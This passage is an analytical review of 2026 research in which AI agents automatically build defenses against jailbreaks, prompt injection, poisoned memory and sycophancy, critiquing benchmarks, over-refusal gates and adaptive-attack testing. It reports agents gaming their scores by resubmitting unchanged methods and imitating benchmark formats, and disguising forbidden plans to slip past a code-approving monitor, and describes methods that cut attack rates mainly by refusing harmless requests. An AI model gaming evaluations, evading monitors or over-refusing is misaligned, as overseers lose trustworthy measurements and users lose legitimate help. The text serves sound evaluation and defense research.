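These figures are a bit too high, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. For a rough estimate of the bias, suppose each of the three benchmarks has 200 test cases, about the average in the study, and a method raises all three scores from 0.40 to 0.70. If the test cases are independent, the combined result has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and the luckiest of 150 equally good methods would look about 8 points better than it is. This bias is sizable, but it can't account for most of a 67% gain.

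The agents also had to preserve the model's general abilities, which were tested on college-level knowledge, grade-school math and following precise instructions. A method failed if the 95% confidence interval of the trained model's score on any of these tests lay entirely below that of the original model's score. With 200 to 300 questions per test, this catches only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods for jailbreaks and prompt injection both lowered instruction-following scores by between 9.5 and 12 points and still passed.

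Even so, Anthropic's summary of the study says that the fixes improved the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities". But Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) have since retitled the paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, dropping the word "reliably", and now claim only to have "largely" preserved capability. None of the three capability tests measures over-refusal, which led to the rejection of many methods in other runs that checked for it.

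### The held-out benchmarks

For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. With the top jailbreak method, Phi-4-mini gave less harmful answers on StrongREJECT, and with the top prompt injection method, Qwen3.5-2B obeyed fewer planted instructions on InjecAgent.

Chen and colleagues then applied the agents' training programs to larger models. The jailbreak method also worked on Olmo-3-7B, which has 1.8 times as many parameters as Phi-4-mini, and the injection method worked on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, twice the size of the original. This test is a little generous, because they used the held-out benchmark both to choose which of the top three methods to carry forward and to judge the larger model, though choosing among three can't inflate a result very much.

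InjecAgent may be an easy held-out test for this kind of training. In the single-benchmark experiment on prompt injection, the winning method barely changed the result on one Tensor Trust test and worsened it on the other, but closed 69% of the headroom on InjecAgent. A method can evidently do well on InjecAgent without having learned to resist injections in general.

The held-out benchmarks are still fixed attack suites. Results on them show that the agents' methods work on attacks the agents hadn't tuned against, whereas RPO largely failed on such attacks in HarmBench. But nobody chose the held-out attacks to exploit a weakness in the new training methods.

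### Petri

Chen and colleagues also tested the winning methods with Petri, Anthropic's open-source audit tool. In Petri, an auditor model talks to the target and tries to make it misbehave, and a judge model scores the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge.

The auditor starts from a short set of instructions for each failure. For jailbreaks, it gives the target an ordinary assistant role and makes a clearly harmful request in a framing of its own, such as a fictional scenario or a false claim of authority. The instructions prohibit reusing known templates. The judge scores the worst behavior in the conversation from 1 to 10. For jailbreaks, 1 means a clear refusal, 5 to 7 means meaningful partial help, and 8 or more means concrete help that someone could act on.

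The Petri audits lasted one, three or five turns. Models trained with the agents' methods beat untrained ones on almost every combination of failure type and audit length, and the larger models never did worse than their untrained versions. For prompt injection, the average score over 100 audits per model fell from 8.7 to 2.1 at three turns. This improvement counts for more than the benchmark gains because no one had used Petri to choose the method.

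Even with an average score of 2.1, some conversations could have failed badly. If every conversation had received either the best or the worst possible score, about 12 in 100 would have received the worst.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether a higher benchmark score meant a better audit. They audited methods from the bottom, middle and top of the leaderboard for two failures, prompt injection and deception.

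| Position on the leaderboard | Prompt injection, Petri score | Deception, Petri score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| 1st percentile | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| 10th percentile | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| Middle | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| Winner | 2.1 | 5.7 |

Lower scores are safer. On prompt injection, a mid-ranked method achieved nearly all of the audit gain, and the top method added only 0.4 points. On deception, the top method was no better than the mid-ranked one. One explanation is that what the agents learned between the middle and top methods was specific to the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also suggest that such small models might have little more to gain, or that the benefit keeps growing, but slowly. Four methods per failure are too few to distinguish these explanations. They didn't run this comparison for jailbreaks.

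### No attacker aimed at the finished models

| Test | Where the attacks come from | Do they react to the trained model? | Did the result help choose the method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbed benchmarks | Fixed test cases, including stored prompts | No | Yes, after every attempt |
| Held-out benchmark | Fixed test cases | No | Only among the top three |
| Petri, one turn | An auditor model invents them | No | No |
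| Petri, three or five turns | An auditor model invents them | Within one conversation | No |

Petri's longer audits are the closest thing in the study to an adaptive attack. The auditor can change its approach after a refusal, but it has only a few turns and learns nothing from earlier conversations. Its instructions also don't describe how the agents trained the model. By comparison, the search program that Nasr and colleagues used could learn from hundreds of attempts at each scenario.

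Chen and colleagues report no test in which an attacker optimized prompts against the finished models, whether by gradient search, reinforcement learning or repeated rewriting, so it isn't clear whether the jailbreak or injection results would hold up under such an attack. MetaSecAlign's training nearly stopped a fixed attack but barely reduced the success of a search attack. The evidence for the agents' methods goes beyond fixed attacks, since they also resisted new attacks written by Petri's auditor, but the auditor wasn't searching for the model's weakest point.

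This gap matters less for some of the other eight failures than for jailbreaks and prompt injections, which come from people who will keep trying to get past defenses. Usually nobody is trying to make a model flatter its users, so a varied set of ordinary conversations may be a reasonable test for flattery.

### Twenty-eight researchers without a computer

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had published on one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea to write up a training method under the same rules as the agents. The researchers then implemented each idea and used it to train the target models three times.

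The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers chose. On jailbreaks, the best of seven human ideas closed 10% of the headroom, while the agents closed 67%. On prompt injection, the best of the three human ideas that passed the ability checks closed 2%, and another closed 15% but failed the checks. The agents cost about $4 an hour each to run, and the researchers were paid $150.

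The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers proposed methods without running anything or seeing a score, while the agents made about 150 attempts and kept the best. Scoring by geometric mean added to the researchers' disadvantage, since a method that fixed two kinds of jailbreak but did nothing for the third got zero, and the researcher had no chance to adjust it. Chen and colleagues say that they don't treat this as a direct comparison, and that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better with more time and resources.

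On jailbreaks, the agents took 14.5 hours to find an acceptable method that beat the best human idea, which its author never got to test. Five agents can train a lot of models in that time, so the result shows the value of making many attempts more than it shows that the agents have better ideas.

Chen and colleagues ran 21 more jailbreak searches, in which the team of agents started with no human idea, one shared idea or five different ones. Starting with human ideas did not improve the result. The teams with five ideas began with a wider range of methods, but within about 20 attempts their methods were no more varied than the other teams', and by the second half of the search nearly every team had settled on one family of methods. An attacker who found a way around that family would probably defeat most of the methods near the top of the leaderboard.

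### Cheating

Agents that can see their score can try to manipulate it. After the runs, a monitoring system checked the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' reasoning, for cheating. One model flagged suspicious records, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each of these in full and confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4% of attempts.

In 26 of the 39 cheating attempts, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that random variation would raise its score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten attempts the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor that approves the code. Some attempts involved more than one of these tactics. Only one attempt, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and Chen and colleagues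 didn't report any of the 39 as a winning method.

Cheating is close to ordinary hill-climbing here. An agent that runs the same method twice and keeps the better score breaks the rules, but it may change one setting slightly and run the method again, which also gives it another chance at a lucky score. The whole leaderboard rewards luck this way, so the fresh tests matter more than a record free of cheating.

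The count is a minimum because it includes only the cases the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

### When Petri became the target

Chen and colleagues ran two larger searches, on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week, optimizing for Petri's score instead of public benchmarks. One audit of 548 conversations measured ten kinds of harm, whereas separate benchmarks would have required 30 to 50 evaluations per model.

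The average Petri score across the ten harms fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger. The ten harms did not include prompt injection. The closest to jailbreaks was "harmful uplift", or helping people do something dangerous. The smaller model's winning method made the least progress on this harm, closing only 9.4% of the headroom. Harmful uplift also got worse in 135 of that model's 340 scored submissions, more often than any other harm.

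In the main experiment, a good Petri score was independent evidence because nobody had selected a method for doing well on the audit. In the larger runs, the agents saw the score after each submission, and the highest-scoring submission that passed the other checks won, so Petri became a benchmark to optimize for. Petri is harder to overfit than a list of stored prompts because a model writes the auditor's side of the conversation, but agents can still learn what this auditor tends to try and what this judge tends to let pass.

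Chen and colleagues guarded against some easy ways to raise the score. They rejected models that refused more harmless requests, produced nonsense, got significantly worse on any one harm, or showed more signs of knowing they were being tested. The last check matters because a model that recognizes an audit could behave well only during audits. But the only safety results they report for these runs are Petri scores, so there's no separate test of whether the gains carry over beyond Petri.

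The same problem affects the study's most striking result. Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 is slightly weaker than Opus 4.8 on a general index of ability, so this was a small trial of a weaker model aligning a stronger one. Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not invent new training methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, using about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

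Anthropic describes this result as nearly matching its production models. However, Sonnet 5 chose its solution for its score on this audit, while Anthropic presumably trained the released model for much broader goals. The 7-point difference therefore probably understates how far apart the two models are. Chen and colleagues say the result covers only the ten failures they measured and doesn't directly apply to the model's overall alignment.

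## Claude agents scored on a single jailbreak benchmark

In the main runs, the agents had to improve on at least three benchmarks because the score was a geometric mean, which is zero if any of them is unchanged. Chen and colleagues thought this requirement was why the fixes also worked on attacks the agents hadn't tuned against. To check, they repeated the search with only one benchmark in the score, so the agents were tuning a defense against one fixed attack suite.

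### One prompt-injection benchmark

One team of agents trained Qwen3.5-2B, the same small model as before, and saw only the model's score on Open-Prompt-Injection. Chen and colleagues then retrained it with the team's best method and scored it on all four prompt-injection benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the attacks do | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Prompt-Injection (the agents' target) | Hide a second task in the text | 70.9% |
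| Tensor Trust hijacking | Try to take over the model's behavior | 2.0% |
| Tensor Trust extraction | Try to extract a secret | −11.9% |
| InjecAgent | Plant instructions in what a tool returns | 69.4% |

On the extraction test, the trained model did worse than the untrained one, so this method would have scored zero in the main runs.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the agents found something specific to the surface features of one benchmark. The InjecAgent result doesn't fit that conclusion very well, and they show it in a chart but discuss only the two Tensor Trust results. Open-Prompt-Injection and InjecAgent both hide an instruction in material that the model is supposed to process, while Tensor Trust's players wrote their attacks to get past other players' defenses. The training may have taught the model to ignore stray instructions, which doesn't help much against someone trying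 to trick it into revealing a secret. This is only a guess, since it rests on one winning method from one run.

### Three jailbreak teams

In the much larger jailbreak version of the experiment, three teams of eight agents each trained Phi-4-mini. One team saw only its HarmBench score, another only its JailbreakBench score, and the third only its score on StrongREJECT, which had been the held-out benchmark in the main run. The teams proposed 1,188 methods in total, and trained and scored 453 of them. Of these, 405 passed the checks on general ability and over-refusal.

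All three teams improved on their own benchmark. For each team, Chen and colleagues took the best method from each of the eight agents and reported the median, which closed 69.3% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. Each agent had only about 19 scored methods, so picking a lucky result explains little of gains this large.

They then tested each team's winner on three scores the team had never seen. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change from the untrained model was within 0.03 of zero for all three teams, with one score rising and two falling. On a benchmark where the untrained model scored 0.5, a change of 0.03 would be 6% of the room left to improve.

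These averages are hard to interpret because only two of the three unseen scores measure resistance to jailbreaks, according to a chart caption in the web version of Chen and colleagues' study. The third is the share of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts that the model answers. A winner could have resisted one unseen set of jailbreaks much better, refused more harmless prompts as a result, and still had an average change of zero. The main finding still holds, because if two of the three scores fell for every team, at least one of them must have been a jailbreak score, though some of the falls may be noise.

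### Refusing more

A model can lower its attack success rate without learning anything about harm. Suppose training makes a model refuse a random share r of all the requests it used to answer, harmful or not. The attack success rate falls to (1 − r) times its old value, so

closed = 1 − (1 − r) × ASR / ASR = r

A model that refuses 80% of all requests, harmful or not, therefore closes 80% of the headroom on any jailbreak benchmark. This includes held-out benchmarks, because the model also refuses requests wrapped in attacks it has never seen. Only testing the model on harmless requests can reveal that it refuses indiscriminately.

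Chen and colleagues did this with a gate, a pass-or-fail check that disqualifies a method whatever its score. With a gate, the search looks for

the method m with the highest closed(m), among methods that answer at least a share f of harmless prompts

Without the condition on harmless prompts, a model that refuses everything would get the best possible score. In the jailbreak runs, f was 0.58, and some methods produced a model that answered only 6% of harmless prompts.

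On HarmBench, the methods that failed the over-refusal gate closed 80.1% of the headroom, compared with 28.6% for the methods that passed. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. At most 48 methods failed any check across the three teams, so the figures for failing methods come from a small sample, but the differences are very large. An agent that ranked its methods by benchmark score alone would have kept developing the ones that refuse nearly everything.

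The 28.6% covers all the HarmBench methods that passed the gate, including the poor ones. The best of them did far better, with a median of 69.3%. The gate stopped over-refusal but still left the agents plenty of ways to raise the score. They overfit to the benchmark, and the methods they found failed to carry over to other jailbreaks.

The gate also allows some extra refusing. For instance, if the untrained model answered 70% of the harmless prompts, a method that only refused more at random could close 17% of the headroom before reaching the floor of 58%. Some of the accepted methods' gains may have come from this.

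Chen and colleagues call their JailbreakBench measure a "joint score". If it counts refusals of harmless prompts as failures, that would help explain why the agents gained least on that benchmark. But the name might just mean that the score pools several attacks.

### The same shortcut in larger models

The same problem arose in the week-long searches on the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models, where agents optimized for Petri's score on ten harms. The combined score multiplies the share of the ten harms that a method improves by the geometric mean of the headroom it closes on those harms.

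| Target model | Best score that passed every gate | Best score that failed only on over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | 21.61 | 48.02 |
| 72 billion parameters | 38.66 | 42.81 |

On the 32B model, 73 of the 340 scored submissions failed a gate, 63 of them for over-refusal alone. Every submission that scored between 21.61 and 48.02 failed the over-refusal gate. The 48.02 submission did better than the winner on nine of the ten harms, often by a lot. It closed 43.2% of the headroom on harmful uplift, compared with the winner's 9.4%, and 57.8% on self-harm, compared with 13.3%. The winner did better only on child safety.

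In these runs Petri's judge also rated over-refusal in each conversation from 1 (none) to 10 (refusing a completely harmless request), with 5 for being overcautious about a request that could have harmful uses. The 48.02 submission averaged 1.871 and the winner 1.047. If every over-refusal had received a 5, about 22% of the submission's conversations and about 1% of the winner's would have contained one.

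A submission failed if the whole 95% confidence interval of its average refusal rating lay above a limit set by the untrained model's interval. For the 32B model the limit was 1.024, and the winner's interval began at exactly 1.024. The 72B winner passed by 0.001. Both winners ended up right at the limit because the agents were rewarded for everything except refusals and kept pushing until they reached it. Among hundreds of submissions, some that refuse slightly too much will also pass by luck, so the winners probably refuse a little more than their ratings suggest.

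On the 72B model, 84 of the 90 rejected submissions failed the over-refusal gate, including all 12 that outscored the winner. The four highest-scoring models, with scores from 43.34 to 54.42, had also lost some of their ability at grade-school math. The best submission that failed only on over-refusal averaged 1.034 against the winner's 1.015, a difference of about three conversations out of 548 by the same rough conversion. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this verdict is noisy.

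They conclude that the real trade-off is between the ten harms as a group and the model's willingness to help, because reducing one harm rarely conflicted with reducing another. They add that 21.61 is only the result they had reached after a week of searching, and that a method might exist that does better without refusing more.

The judge rated over-refusal only on the audit's own conversations, in which the auditor tries to draw out harmful behavior. A model that had started refusing ordinary questions about medicine or chemistry could pass if the auditor never asked any. The jailbreak runs were less exposed to this problem because they seem to have used JailbreakBench's separate set of harmless prompts.

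### A higher rank and a safer model

Raising scores on one benchmark barely helped on the others. Raising scores on several may not keep making a model safer either, since the middle-ranked methods did about as well as the top-ranked ones in the Petri audits of the main runs.

The ranking included only methods that passed the ability tests and improved every benchmark, so the middle-ranked method was better than a typical attempt. But the model did significantly worse in the audit after training with the lowest-ranked deception method than it did without the training, so a method can improve every benchmark slightly and still make a model less honest in conversation.

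One explanation Chen and colleagues offer is that the benefit shrinks in proportion to the score rather than stopping. If each doubling of the headroom closed lowered the audit score by the same amount, going from 10% to 40% would help twice as much as going from 40% to 80%, and the benefit would appear to level off.

For prompt injection, a simpler explanation may be that Petri's lowest score is 1, so the middle method, at 2.5, could improve by at most 1.5 points. That doesn't explain the deception scores, where the best methods stayed above 5.

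Chen and colleagues present this as "a question rather than a result". They audited only one method at each rank, so an unusual method could distort the whole curve.

Another of their experiments suggests that methods with similar scores can differ a lot in safety. They reran the search on sycophancy and power seeking, but limited the agents to training methods that another Claude model judged surprising given the existing literature. On sycophancy, the best surprising method closed 34% of the headroom, compared with 23% for the best ordinary one, but it did worse in the Petri audit and only just beat the untrained model there. On power seeking, the best method of each kind closed 41%, but the surprising one was far safer in the audit. These are single runs, but choosing by benchmark score alone would have meant picking the less safe sycophancy method and having no basis for choosing between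 the power-seeking ones.

In the ten main runs, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run. If audit results stop improving around the middle of the leaderboard, much of the later search raised the score without making the models safer.

### Why the gains didn't carry over

The simplest explanation for the single-benchmark failures is that the agents trained models to recognize one kind of attack. The agents knew the benchmark's name, got a score after every attempt, and could build training examples to match. For example, HarmBench's jailbreaks add an odd string of text to a harmful request, so a model could learn to refuse odd text without getting better at recognizing harmful requests. MetaSecAlign's training on a fixed template left a similar gap.

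How a benchmark grades answers may also matter. StrongREJECT scores how harmful a response is, so a model could improve its score by giving vague, useless answers to harmful requests. Another benchmark's judge might grade the same answers differently. The scores alone don't show whether a model improved by giving vaguer answers.

Small models and short training can't be the whole explanation, because the main runs had the same limits and their winners did improve on held-out benchmarks. They could still contribute, since a larger model, or one trained for longer, might learn a more general rule from the same narrow data. Chen and colleagues ran the single-benchmark searches only on models with 2 and 3.8 billion parameters. The methods they applied to larger models came from agents that had tuned on several benchmarks.

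The comparison with the main runs is also imperfect because the jailbreak teams had eight agents and the main run had five. The over-refusal gate may have differed too. Chen and colleagues say they left it "unchanged" in the single-benchmark runs, but their description of how methods qualified in the main runs mentions only the three ability tests. If the main jailbreak run had no such gate, some of its success on StrongREJECT could have come from refusing more, which helps on every jailbreak benchmark. That would make tuning on several benchmarks look better than it is.

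The transfer tests also covered only one winner per team. Each jailbreak winner was the best of roughly 135 methods that passed the gates, and the highest-scoring method is the one most likely to have exploited something peculiar to the benchmark. A method from the middle of the list might have transferred better. The three winners may also be similar to each other, and so not very independent evidence, because jailbreak teams in other runs by Chen and colleagues nearly always settled on one family of methods.

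Chen and colleagues recommend that agents tune on as many benchmarks as possible, because it's hard to predict which single benchmark will produce a fix that carries over. The advice is sensible, but their experiments compare one benchmark with three or more, and don't show how many are enough or whether the number of benchmarks matters as much as the variety of attacks in them. Two of the three jailbreak scores in the main run came from the same source, JailbreakBench, but used different kinds of attack.

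## Defenses that an AI agent rewrites after each failure

The agents in the last two sections tuned models on benchmarks that other people had built. An agent can also write its own attacks, or collect the ones that got through, and revise the defense in response. The list of attacks then grows as the defense fails, and developers present this as a solution to fixed suites going out of date.

### Fifty variations on one example

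*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that starts from a single example of a model misbehaving. The developers tested it on sycophancy, political bias and "nesting jailbreaks", which combine several simple tricks in one request. The main target was Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. A3 came out of the same Anthropic fellowship program as the study by Chen and colleagues.

From the first example, the agent writes a hypothesis about the kind of request that makes the model fail. It then writes more hypotheses, each at most two changes away from an earlier one. For every hypothesis, Anthropic's Bloom software generates 20 harmful requests, and the agent gets 20 harmless ones that look similar. Before writing each new hypothesis, the agent checks how often the earlier harmful requests made the model fail and how often the model refused the harmless ones. Ten rounds produce 50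 to 60 hypotheses, or 1,000 to 1,200 harmful requests.

The agent puts 70% of this material into a training set, 20% into a validation set and 10% into an "out-of-distribution" set. Training and validation requests come from the same hypotheses. For the last set, the agent picks hypotheses that differ from the rest, such as the most complicated ones.

A second agent then fine-tunes the model over 30 rounds, with a log of all earlier results. It chooses the learning rate and other settings, the weight of each hypothesis, and how much ordinary training data to mix in so that the model doesn't forget its other skills. Its goal is to

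minimize the share of harmless requests refused, subject to a failure rate below 5% and a loss of at most 1% on ability tests

Chen and colleagues rewarded their agents for reducing failures and set a limit on refusals, and the agents refused about as often as the limit allowed. A3 instead rewards fewer refusals and requires a failure rate under 5%, so once the agent meets that requirement, it gains nothing by refusing more.

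Zhang and colleagues report that A3 failed much less often than the original model on all three problems. For nested jailbreaks, they also tried a simpler, non-adaptive method that generates ten times as many prompts as it needs, keeps the tenth that draw the worst answers, and trains the model on corrected answers to those. The resulting model failed on 19% of the validation requests and 12.7% of the out-of-distribution ones, missing the 5% target on both. It also refused 8.3% of the harmless validation requests, and its validation result was far from the best trade-offs A3 found.

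Oddly, the simpler method did better on the set that was supposed to be harder. Chance could be part of the reason, because the out-of-distribution set contains only five or six hypotheses. With about 110 harmful requests, a rate of 12.7% has a margin of error of roughly ±6 points, and more if requests from the same hypothesis tend to succeed or fail together. The simpler method also trained on its own prompts, so neither test set matched its training data. A3's validation requests did match its training data, which favors A3 on the validation set.

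### What the defender's own test set can show

A test set from the defender's own generator can show that a model has learned more than the exact sentences it trained on, and it can rank two settings of the same method. But because the same generator wrote the training and test attacks, both sets lack any type of attack it fails to produce. A3 also generates its attacks before fine-tuning, so they are adapted to the original model. No attacker in the study searched for weaknesses in the fine-tuned model.

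For two of the three problems, Zhang and colleagues also used benchmarks from other researchers. On these benchmarks, the rate of sycophantic answers fell from 68.0% to 42.0%, and the score for political neutrality rose from 45.7% to 70.4%. On A3's own out-of-distribution set for sycophancy, a fine-tuned model failed only 5.3% of the time. The two sycophancy tests use different questions, so their rates are not directly comparable, but the 5.3% alone would make the problem look nearly solved.

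They report no such outside check for jailbreaks, so the results on nested jailbreaks come entirely from requests that A3 generated, labeled and split itself, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. A held-out jailbreak benchmark, like the one Chen and colleagues used, would have helped.

### The case for continual revision

A3 produces a finished model, but other systems from 2026 are meant to keep changing while in use. They revise text or software around the model, which is much faster than retraining it.

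Developers of these defenses argue that nobody can list, before release, every way an AI agent might fail, and that attackers keep changing their methods. At present, a person has to read each failure, work out the cause and edit the defense, and the same attack keeps working until they finish. If a program can make the repair, an attack stops working soon after it first succeeds.

This is a good argument against leaving a defense unchanged for a year. The revised defense may still fail against kinds of attack it hasn't been exposed to, and the systems below differ a lot in how well they test for this.

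### Policies and rules from failed runs

*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HARD, a system that revises an AI agent's harness. The harness is the software around the model that controls what the model reads and which of its proposed actions are carried out. HARD changes two parts of it: a written security policy in the model's instructions and a "gate", a set of patterns that block matching commands.

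In each round, HARD runs an agent on a set of attacks and collects the failures. A language model assigns each failure to the gate if a pattern could catch the harmful command, or to the policy if stopping it takes judgment. HARD then prompts a model to rewrite the policy or add gate rules, eight failures at a time, with instructions to write general principles and avoid copying details from the benchmark.

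The attacks come from AgentCanary, a benchmark that three of HARD's developers helped create. HARD learned from half the tasks of each attack type, and the table gives attack success rates on the other half. In "direct injection" the user gives the malicious instruction, so it is closer to what other researchers call a jailbreak.

| Attack | No defense | Best handcrafted defense | HARD, gate only | HARD, policy only | HARD, both |
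|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 66.3% | 36.1% | 53.0% | 16.9% | 12.1% |
| Indirect injection | 20.5% | 19.2% | 19.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Poisoned memory | 63.9% | 36.5% | 30.8% | 32.7% | 13.9% |
| Poisoned skills (add-on tools) | 60.5% | 39.5% | 45.7% | 12.3% | 7.4% |
| Adaptive, rewritten prompts | 36.1% | 30.1% | 32.5% | 27.7% | 26.5% |
| Adaptive, spread over several turns | 30.9% | 24.1% | 26.5% | 4.8% | 12.1% |

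These numbers are slightly uncertain because the paper's text gives different figures for the same tests, such as 6.7% instead of 13.9% for poisoned memory. With either set of figures, HARD did much better than the three handcrafted defenses on new tasks of the four fixed types.

HARD's advantage over the best handcrafted defense nearly disappears against the first adaptive attack, which keeps the malicious goal and rewrites the prompt after seeing the agent's behavior and a judge's feedback. HARD had cut the success of fixed direct injections by about four-fifths, but cut that of the rewritten prompts by only about a quarter. The rates are consistent with a test of 83 tasks, on which HARD failed 22 times and the best handcrafted defense failed 25 times, a difference that could easily be chance.

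The adaptive attack also looks weak. It succeeded against the undefended agent only 36.1% of the time, while fixed direct injections succeeded 66.3% of the time. The two tests may use different tasks, but if they use the same ones, the search made the attacks less effective.

In the second adaptive attack, the attacker splits the goal into several innocent-looking requests and writes each one after seeing what the agent has done so far. The policy-only version of HARD did well, holding the attack's success rate to 4.8%. However, HARD had apparently learned from other attacks of the same kind, since Ruan and colleagues also report success rates on an "evolution split" of these attacks.

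The multi-turn attack also shows that rules written in response to failures may generalize poorly. Over five rounds the gate grew from no rules to 97. The success rate fell from 36.6% to 23.2% on the attacks used to write the rules, but only from 28.9% to 26.5% on the test attacks. In one test the attacker assembled a forbidden command in pieces over several messages, and none of the 18 gate rules then in force matched it. The policy-only version refused, because its policy covered disguised commands and intentions that build up over time. When HARD had both parts, it responded to many failures by updating the gate, so it had fewer chances to add such principles to the policy. That may be why the combined version did worse here than the policy alone.

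The policy also has gaps. After one failure, HARD wrote a principle that exempted authorized administrators. The next time, the attacker framed the request as an official audit, and the agent relied on the exemption and carried out the request without checking who was asking. An attacker who could read the policy would presumably start with this exemption, but Ruan and colleagues don't describe giving either adaptive attacker the policy.

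Some of HARD's safety gains came with a drop in completed tasks. Under indirect injection, the policy-only agent completed 6.7% of users' tasks, compared with 24.2% for the undefended agent. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the defense in a test on poisoned memory, the attack success rate fell from 63.9% to 20.3%, but the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 57.8% to 7.2%. The test of ordinary work without attacks has only 25 tasks, so it would detect only a large drop.

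### Remembering past jailbreaks

Two jailbreak defenses work more like a memory of past attacks. The simpler one, *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026), starts with no rules. When a jailbreak succeeds, a language model writes a rule that describes the disguise, such as a story within a story, but not the harmful topic. A classifier compares each later request with the stored disguises, and the system refuses or restricts its answer if one matches.

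Hu and Hooi tested it against four families of jailbreaks, all built on harmful requests from AdvBench. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of CodeChameleon, which hides requests in code, fell from 58.0% to 1.9%. Across all four families and three models, the success rate with the defense was 3.5% or less, as scored by a language-model judge. In a batch-by-batch test on a Gemini model, attacks nearly stopped working after the first 20 prompts.

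The memory started empty for each attack family, and no rule came from a prompt the system hadn't yet answered, which prevents one kind of leakage. But every prompt in a stream came from the same family, so after the first few failures the test measured how well the system recognized a disguise it had just seen. There's no result for a memory built on three families and tested on the fourth.

On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the refusal rate rose from 3.6% with no rules to 9.6% after all four families, although according to the abstract over-refusal doesn't increase as the memory grows. Hu and Hooi attribute the increase to the classifier mistaking phrases like "kill a process" for attacks. That may be right, but the same mistakes caused no extra refusals when no rules were stored. They also say that the defense withstood an adaptive attack that combined several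 disguises to avoid the rules, but they don't report the attack's success rate.

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a larger memory that also draws on outside sources. The system searches for public jailbreak datasets and papers about jailbreaks, and a language model summarizes the papers. One agent compares each user request with stored prompts and strategies, and a second compares the model's answer with stored bad answers. If the first agent misses a jailbreak and the second catches it, the system adds the prompt to its memory.

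GuardrailAgent detected 93.9% of jailbreaks against ChatGLM3-6B, compared with 72.0% for Meta's Llama Guard 4 filter. It wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. Chang and colleagues chose older target models with weak built-in protection, so the results mostly reflect the filter.

The 93.9% is weak evidence about unseen attacks, because for about seven of the ten attack types in the test, the memory already held a summary of the paper that introduced the attack or prompts from the collection it came from. Detection was perfect for AIM and DevMode, two role-play templates from a collection in the memory, and 87.5% for WildJailbreak, whose prompts were not in the listed sources. PAIR prompts, which vary much more than copies of a template, were the hardest to detect on average. Detection of PAIR was 70.0% to 76.9%, depending on the target model, even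 though the memory held both PAIR prompts and a summary of the PAIR paper.

Some of the false alarms come from collecting examples without human review. For example, a harmless request for a one-day tour of Rome matched a stored "jailbreak", taken from a public dataset, that was itself a request for a travel itinerary.

Chang and colleagues also tested the feedback on its own, starting with no stored examples. After about 90 adversarial prompts, the first agent's detection rate had risen from 3.3% to 80.0%. Detecting attacks built on fixed templates took only a few examples, while PAIR and TAP remained much harder to detect.

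### Inventing the next attack from a report

HASTE, by Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), aims to defend an agent against more than the attacks it has already seen. A team often learns about a new attack from a paper or a few examples, long before anyone builds a benchmark for it. HASTE uses this material to rewrite the agent's harness, here a Python file with safety instructions and controls on what the agent may do.

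In HASTE, one model summarizes how the attack works. In each of five rounds, a second model writes a safety specification, and a third writes new attack cases along with harmless tasks to catch overcautious repairs. A fourth changes the code to fit the specification without seeing the new cases. The test results then go back to the models that write specifications and attacks. The attack writer also sees the current code, so it can look for remaining weaknesses. HASTE resembles systems that train an attacker alongside the defense, but its attacker is an ordinary language model following instructions.

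The table gives average results over several models that ran the agent. Agent-SafetyBench has 2,000 tasks covering many kinds of unsafe behavior, and STAC has 483 cases in which a series of harmless-looking tool calls adds up to harm. For the final test, Xiong and colleagues excluded the tasks HASTE had seen and used different judge models.

| Defense | Agent-SafetyBench, unsafe | Agent-SafetyBench, safe and completed | STAC, unsafe |
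|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 44.5% | 65.0% |
| HASTE, from papers alone | 35.8% | 49.8% | 29.1% |
| HASTE, with example cases | 28.5% | 58.4% | 15.8% |
| Meta-Harness, with the same example cases | 32.0% | 49.9% | 16.3% |

HASTE's best version was clearly better at completing tasks safely than Meta-Harness, an earlier system that revises code using a fixed set of cases, but only slightly better on STAC. The examples came from the same benchmarks as the tests, so the version that worked from papers alone better indicates how HASTE would perform against a new threat. That version still left the agent unsafe on more than a third of Agent-SafetyBench tasks. Results also varied widely between runs. For one model on STAC, the unsafe rate averaged 39% with a standard deviation of 27 points over three runs, so a developer who runs HASTE once could get a very good harness or a poor one.

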